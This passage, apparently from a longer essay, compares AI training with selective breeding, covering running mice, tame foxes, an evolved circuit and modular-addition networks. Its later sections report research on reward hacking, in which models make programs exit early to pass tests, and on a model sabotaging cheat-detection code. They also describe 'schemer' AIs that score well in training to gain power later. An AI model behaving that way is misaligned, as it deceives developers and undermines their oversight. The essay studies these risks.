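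No term in the equation describes a mechanism. In one kennel, the dogs that come most often might be the greediest, and in another they might be the ones most afraid of being alone. If heritability is 0.2 in both kennels and the breeders choose equally strictly, both averages will rise to 52.

A related formula predicts changes in traits that the breeder ignores. If she selects on trait *X*, the response in another trait *Y* is:

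R<sub>Y</sub> = (C<sub>XY</sub> / V<sub>X</sub>) × S

C<sub>XY</sub> measures how much the heritable parts of the two traits vary together, and V<sub>X</sub> is the total variance of *X*. Suppose dogs that answer more calls also tend to have more white fur, with a C<sub>XY</sub> of 5 and a V<sub>X</sub> of 100. The white share of the average coat will then grow by an extra half a percentage point each generation. The formula holds whether one gene affects both traits or two genes are inherited together.

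Both formulas are reliable only over short periods, because selection changes the genetic variation they depend on. Ten more generations at the same rate would bring the kennel to 72 calls, but the rate may not last.

### Mice that run three times as far

Theodore Garland and his colleagues have been breeding mice for running since 1993. They bought 224 laboratory mice, let them mate at random for two generations and divided the descendants into eight separate lines of ten pairs each. In four lines they breed from the mice that run most. In the other four, the controls, they choose parents at random.

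The researchers give each mouse they test a running wheel for six days when it is six to eight weeks old. A sensor counts the turns on the fifth and sixth days, after the mouse has had time to get over any fear of a new object. In the selected lines, the male and female with the highest counts in each family become parents, but they never mate with their own siblings. The count alone decides which mice in a family breed, so the researchers don't favor a particular way of running.

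In *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice*, Swallow, Carter and Garland reported that the selected lines ran 75 per cent more than the controls after ten generations. From this response they calculated a heritability of about 0.19, or 0.28 after correcting for selection within families. The lines stopped improving somewhere between generations 17 and 27. Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* that the experiment has passed 100 generations and that the selected mice still run about three times as far as the controls.

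Garland, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *How to run far*, compared the lines at generation 43. The selected mice made 2.85 times as many turns a day as the controls, and the four selected lines did not differ significantly from one another in this total. The control lines did differ, because they had diverged by chance. Average speed, however, differed significantly among the selected lines but not among the controls. Line 3 ran fastest but for the fewest minutes, and line 8 ran slowest but for the most. A mouse that runs at 20 turns a minute for 400 minutes makes the same number of turns as one that runs at 25 turns a minute for 320.

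Males and females also reached similar totals in different ways. Selected females ran 2.45 times as fast as control females but for only slightly longer, and the difference in running time was not significant when the researchers analysed females alone. Selected males ran about twice as fast as control males and for about one and a half times as long.

One cause of the differences between lines is a rare mutation that halves a mouse's hind-leg muscle if inherited from both parents. It also enlarges the heart, liver and other organs. About 7 per cent of the gene copies in the original population carried the mutation. A new line founded by ten pairs of mice had 40 copies of the gene, so it would have started with about three mutated copies on average and could easily lose them by chance. Hillis and Garland (2023), in *Multiple solutions at the genomic level in response to selective breeding*,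 report that every mouse in line 3 had two copies of the mutation by generation 36, while line 6 still had both affected and unaffected mice at generation 98. Population models suggest that selection favoured the mutation in the running lines, although a breeder designing a mouse to run would probably not have chosen to halve its leg muscle.

Castro, Garland and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice*, tested whether fast-running lines have fast muscles and long-running lines have muscles that don't tire. They stimulated the calf muscles of anaesthetised females at generation 90.

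| Line | Running style at generation 43 | Top speed at which calf muscles shorten | Share of initial force the muscles could sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fastest, for the least time | 25.2 mm per second | 98% |
| 8 | Slowest, for the most time | 50.3 mm per second | 36% |

The result was the opposite of what they had expected. The samples were small, about six mice in each of these lines, and 47 generations separated the two sets of measurements. But the differences were large, and a biologist looking only at the muscles would have guessed the running styles the wrong way round.

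According to Hillis and Garland, the lines also differ in aggression between males, mothers' aggression, behaviour in tests of anxiety, levels of a stress hormone and the ability to clear a parasitic worm from the gut. They also compared DNA from the selected and control mice, leaving out one selected line at a time. Leaving out line 3 revealed 19 regions that had not stood out consistently with all four lines included, and leaving out each of the others revealed 12, 8 and 6. If all four lines had changed in the same places, leaving one out should have made little difference.

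The evidence about motivation is less specific. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) summarises studies showing that selected mice differ from controls in brain systems that use dopamine, serotonin and the body's own cannabinoids, all involved in reward. Garland and colleagues add that the cannabinoid changes differ between males and females. These findings suggest that selected mice want to run more as well as being better at it, but they don't establish that each line has its own kind of motivation. Selected mice are also more active than controls in cages without wheels, though by a smaller margin.

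Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to get past the plateau by crossing lines 7 and 8, which might have lost different useful genes by chance. The first hybrids ran farther than the average of their parents' lines, but this advantage was gone after nine more generations of selection. In both line 8 and the hybrid line, genes that made mice run faster tended to make them run for less time. Selection on total distance makes little progress when a gain in speed comes with a loss in running time. The heritability of total distance in the hybrids was also close to zero, and by the breeder's equation, even strict selection then produces almost no response. Low heritability apparently didn't cause the original plateau, though, because distance was still heritable in the selected lines at about generation 20. The researchers had the resources for only one hybrid line, so another cross might have turned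 out differently.

### Foxes that approach people

Running distance is easy to count, but tameness is closer to obedience. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described it in *American Scientist* in 1999. They started with 30 males and 100 females from commercial fur farms. Every month, from the age of one month to about seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then graded the pup, giving the lowest grade to foxes that fled or bit. Later the team had to add a top grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs.

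Usually no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females became parents. The team didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that upbringing would not hide inherited differences. Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. By 1999, the figure was between 70 and 80 per cent.

Trut's account suggests part of the mechanism. Ordinary farm foxes begin to fear new things at about six weeks, but the selected foxes began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. Their stress hormones also fell to about half the normal level after 12 generations and about a quarter after 30. The breeders graded foxes on whether they came to a hand, not on fear, hormones or the timing of development, but foxes that became afraid later were more likely to come.

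The foxes also acquired a skill that nobody had tested for. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues found that the tame fox pups followed a person's pointing to hidden food as well as dog puppies did, and better than fox pups from an unselected population. In Sober's terms, there was selection for approaching people and selection of the ability to follow pointing.

More famously, some of the foxes had white patches, floppy ears and curly tails. Belyaev thought that these traits, which many domestic animals share, were by-products of selection for tameness. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and found photographs from the 1920s of tame foxes with white patches. Some of the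 traits were therefore older than the experiment. In a small breeding population, they could also have become more common by chance. Lord and colleagues did not dispute that selection had made the foxes tamer. Trut and two colleagues disputed the comparison with the Canadian foxes in a 2020 reply.

Trut's own figures show why it is better to consider traits separately. A white star on the forehead occurred in 12,400 per 100,000 selected foxes, compared with 710 per 100,000 unselected ones. For floppy ears, the figures were 230 and 170. The difference in white stars needs an explanation, although the cause could be inbreeding or a gene close to one for tameness. The difference in floppy ears is too small to support a theory about why domestic animals have them.

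With several selected and control lines, as in Garland's experiment, researchers could have seen whether white patches appeared every time. Controls can change too. *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock* reports an experiment that bred mice for tameness. Contact time fell over the generations in both control groups, even though the researchers had chosen the parents at random. Without those controls, they would have misjudged the effect of selection.

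In 2018, Anna Kukekova and colleagues sequenced the genomes of ten tame foxes, ten from a line bred for aggression and ten ordinary farm foxes. They found 103 regions that differed in ways that might reflect selection, though some of these differences probably arose by chance because each line was small. The result does not support the idea of a single gene for tameness. In the mouse experiment, the main signal was at two neighbouring places on one chromosome. The two species started with different variants, and the breeders used different tests to select them.

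### A circuit that works on one chip

A breeder starts with an animal that already has a body and a long evolutionary history, so it is hard to say how much of its intricacy comes from the breeding. In an experiment published in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex started instead from random settings and evolved an electronic circuit to distinguish two tones.

He used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a user can change by loading a string of bits. He confined the circuit to a square of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. A computer generated 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip and played it bursts of two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. Each string's score depended on how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the tones. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next 50, with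 some mixing and random changes.

A human designer would normally include a clock, a component that ticks at a steady rate, to time the waves. Thompson provided none, and each cell reacts in billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones change. Even so, after several thousand generations he had a circuit that gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

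Thompson fixed cells at a constant value to find out which ones the circuit needed. Fewer than 40 of the 100 were necessary. Several of these had no chain of connections through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through stray electrical effects that designers try to suppress.

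When Thompson loaded the same bits into another part of the same chip, the circuit performed worse until about 100 more generations of selection there restored its performance. It also became unreliable at temperatures well outside the range in which it had evolved. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between cells of the same design, which designers ignore because they want a circuit that works on every chip. But Thompson tested every candidate on the same 100 cells, so a circuit that relied on their peculiarities could score as well as one that didn't.

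In later experiments, Thompson tested each candidate on several chips from different factories and at different temperatures. Circuits that depended on one chip's peculiarities then scored badly. A breeder does the same when she has strangers as well as the owner call the dog. She still doesn't design the mechanism, but she rules out some that would have passed the easier test.

The tone circuit also shows how a short specification can produce a circuit that is hard to explain. "Tell a low tone from a high one" takes a few words, and the bits for the circuit would fit in a short paragraph. But explaining how the circuit works also requires describing the physics of that particular piece of silicon.

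### Two ways to add on a clock

Thompson's computer changed bits at random and kept what worked. Engineers usually train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*. If *w* is 0.5 and the input is 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. At this value of *w*, the error falls at a rate of 8 per unit increase in *w*. With a step size of 0.05, training adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to *w*, making it 0.9. The output becomes 1.8, which is closer to 3.

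This calculation uses only the parameter's effect on the error. In a large network, it doesn't depend on whether the parameter belongs to a part that recognises voices or a part that has memorised the answers.

Researchers have studied what such training produces on a simple task called modular addition. This works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 plus 7 is 3. In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small network did it. The network represented each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and used multiplication to combine two angles into their sum.

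Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same sums could use a different method. The networks added numbers on a clock with 59 hours, but the method can be explained with 12. The second kind of network finds the point halfway between two numbers' positions on the dial instead of adding their angles. For 2 and 4, that point lies towards 3, and for 8 and 10, it lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and 3 and 9 are at opposite ends of the same line through the centre. This line, like a cut through a pizza, therefore gives the answer.

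This method's weakness is that the point halfway between opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre of the dial, which lies on every line. On a clock with 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The networks dealt with this by using several dials with the numbers in different orders, since a pair that is far apart on one dial may be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or its random starting values could determine which method it learned. Some networks used both methods at once.

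For a while, this was a standard example of one task leading to different algorithms, but later work has made the difference look smaller. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza networks are versions of one more general procedure, in which each group of neurons uses its own dial to narrow down the possible answers and the correct answer is the only one that all the groups favour. A second paper that year, by some of the same researchers, compared the shapes of the networks' internal representations and concluded that the two designs compute the sum in essentially the same way.

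Whether there is one mechanism or two therefore depends partly on how much detail a description includes, as it did for Fodor's frog. The general procedure may be enough to predict whether a network will add correctly, but the details are needed to alter a particular group of neurons or to predict which sums the network will answer with the least confidence. The later work also gives us less reason to assume that different-looking circuits will behave differently. But clock addition is a small, exact task with a complete set of right answers, and there is much less reason to expect only one procedure for being helpful or obedient.

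### The same answers under different instructions

Several studies in late 2025 tested whether training language models on the same outputs could lead to different general behaviour. They used *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers train a model with an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove the instruction and see how the model behaves.

Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. A model trained this way normally learns to do both. But when they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and kept the answers the same, the model later answered ordinary English questions in English, still in capitals.

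Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. A model that already follows instructions will write Spanish when told to, so training puts little pressure on it to change its usual language. The model isn't told to write in capitals, so training changes its general habits until it does. In the terms used earlier for the pups, the model trained without the instruction learned "write Spanish", while the model trained with it could pass the same test using a rule it already had, "write what the instruction says".

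The same method works on more harmful traits. Models trained to write code with hidden security flaws sometimes become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues found that adding an instruction during training that asked for the bad behaviour greatly reduced this effect. Nevan Wichers and colleagues independently trained models on programs that passed the supplied tests without solving the general problem. When the training instructions asked for such code, the models were less likely to write it later, and they still learned most of the useful skills in the examples.

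In these studies the researchers supplied the answers, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit early in a way that the test software counted as a pass. It then misbehaved in other situations too. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but measures of wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

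Both models cheated and got high scores in training, so a developer who looked only at the scores could not have told them apart. An instruction of about a sentence affected whether the cheating came with a general tendency to undermine the people in charge. This shows that the behaviour being scored doesn't always determine a model's broader disposition, and that developers can influence that disposition by changing what the behaviour means in context. It doesn't show that the same scores and the same inputs would have led to different motives, because the instruction was part of the input.

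Two boys take biscuits from a tin and get to eat them. One boy's parents told him to help himself, and the other's told him not to. Both boys have learned to take biscuits, but only the second has learned that he can gain by ignoring his parents.

### Which motives score well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a general way to think about such cases in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (December 2025). They treat an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside it that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when training rewards the behaviour it leads to, and loses influence when training penalises that behaviour. To predict what an AI will want, one should ask which patterns would cause themselves to be selected and how likely each was to arise.

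Suppose developers train an assistant to obey its users, and human graders score the results. The graders make mistakes, and on 5 tasks in every 100 they prefer an answer that only looks obedient. An assistant that sincerely wants to do what its users ask will satisfy the graders on 95 tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could do better:

- The assistant wants a high score, or something closely tied to getting one, and gives the graders whatever they prefer.
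- It wants something that it can get only after training, such as power over its own future, and scores well so that developers will keep and use it. Researchers call such a system a *schemer*.
- It has a patchwork of narrower drives, each suited to some of the tasks, which together happen to earn a high score.

All three could score 100, so selection on scores would favour them over sincere obedience but not over one another, as with the two circuits that obeyed equally often. Which one emerged would then depend on which arose first or most easily. A bias towards simple mechanisms might favour a single goal over a patchwork. Early training on human writing might favour motives that are common in people. A system that reasons about its score on every task might also be slower than one with a suitable habit.

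The model shows why developers should worry about even rare scoring errors, and it suggests two remedies. They can correct the five faulty judgments, so that sincere obedience also scores 100. Or they can tell the assistant that a certain shortcut is allowed, as in inoculation prompting, so that an obedient assistant can take it and keep its score without becoming a different kind of assistant.

But the model predicts a particular motive only after someone estimates how likely each pattern was to arise, and nobody can measure that well. Mallen and Shlegeris present the model as a simplification. It omits, for example, developers who notice a suspicious motive and retrain the system, and an AI that revises its own aims by thinking about them. The patterns also may not be separate things that compete. In the one-parameter example, training changed a single number, and in a large network the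 same parameters can contribute to many patterns.

### Whether training resembles breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured reproductive success but produced people who use contraception. Critics of the comparison reply that training is more like breeding dogs. Trainers choose the situations a system meets and the behaviour they reward, as a breeder chooses the conditions her dogs live in and the test they must pass. On this view, dogs should be judged by whether they behave as breeders wanted, and most do. It doesn't matter whether dogs care about copies of their genes, because no breeder was trying to make them care.

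Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison in response to Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will make them selfish. Hendrycks pointed out that AI systems vary, that some succeed more than others, and that the successful ones pass on their features. These are the conditions for natural selection, which usually produces creatures that look after themselves. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet these conditions but reply that dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to copy, alter or discard.

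They distinguish two ways an intelligent designer can affect evolution, by directing variation and by guiding selection. The table applies this distinction to the cases in this section.

| Process | Source of new variants | What decides which variants last |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Reproduction in the surroundings |
| Breeding mice or foxes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The breeder's test |
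| Thompson's circuit | Random changes to bits, and mixing | A computed score |
| Gradient descent | Calculated changes to every parameter | The same error or score that guided the changes |
| Writing a program | The programmer's understanding | The programmer's judgment |

Boudry and Friederich think that guided selection matters more than directed variation, and it is certainly the reason to expect dogs to be friendlier than wolves. But a breeder who controls reproduction controls only the test, and gets the tested outcome in whatever form the available variation provides. The mice and foxes are evidence against taking literally their claim that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". Nobody wanted running mice with half the usual leg muscle, and Belyaev's team was not trying to delay the age at which foxes become afraid.

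Boudry and Friederich caution that a domesticated system needn't be safe, since breeders made some dogs aggressive on purpose and an army could do the same with AI weapons. They also warn that systems which copied themselves without human control would be like feral animals, and ordinary natural selection could then favour selfishness.

They consider the objection that an intelligent system might work out which traits its trainers want and pretend to have them, whereas no dog can plan its behaviour around its breeder's long-term aims. They reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who needed selection to explain where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't rule out Mallen and Shlegeris's schemer. That system only needs some aim that it can pursue better after training,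 such as protecting a forest, and training might have produced that aim for reasons unrelated to selfishness.

The comparison with breeding is weakest on variation. Garland's team could choose only among the mice that were born, and couldn't adjust a mouse's genes to make it run farther. Gradient descent calculates a useful change for every parameter at every step. It also works on one network that keeps changing, whereas a breeder works on a population of animals whose genes stay the same for life. In these respects, training is more like learning, since people also acquire detailed habits within a lifetime, though they can't choose what their brains find rewarding the way trainers can choose what to reward.

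Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to breeding. Training can strengthen only the actions that the model tries, so if the model never tries an honest way of solving a hard problem, rewarding honesty can't reinforce that approach. Developers' instructions and examples affect what the model tries, much as the founders of a line affect what a breeder can select.

Gradient descent alters a network's internal parameters directly, but trainers still don't write the mechanism, because the size and direction of each change depend only on its effect on the error. If two sets of parameters give the same answers to every training question, the error provides no basis for moving from one to the other. Trainers can also make the score depend on the network's internals. They often penalise large parameter values, for instance, and they could penalise a pattern of activity that they associate with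 lying. The network might then stop lying, or it might keep lying with a different pattern of activity, and either change would improve the score.
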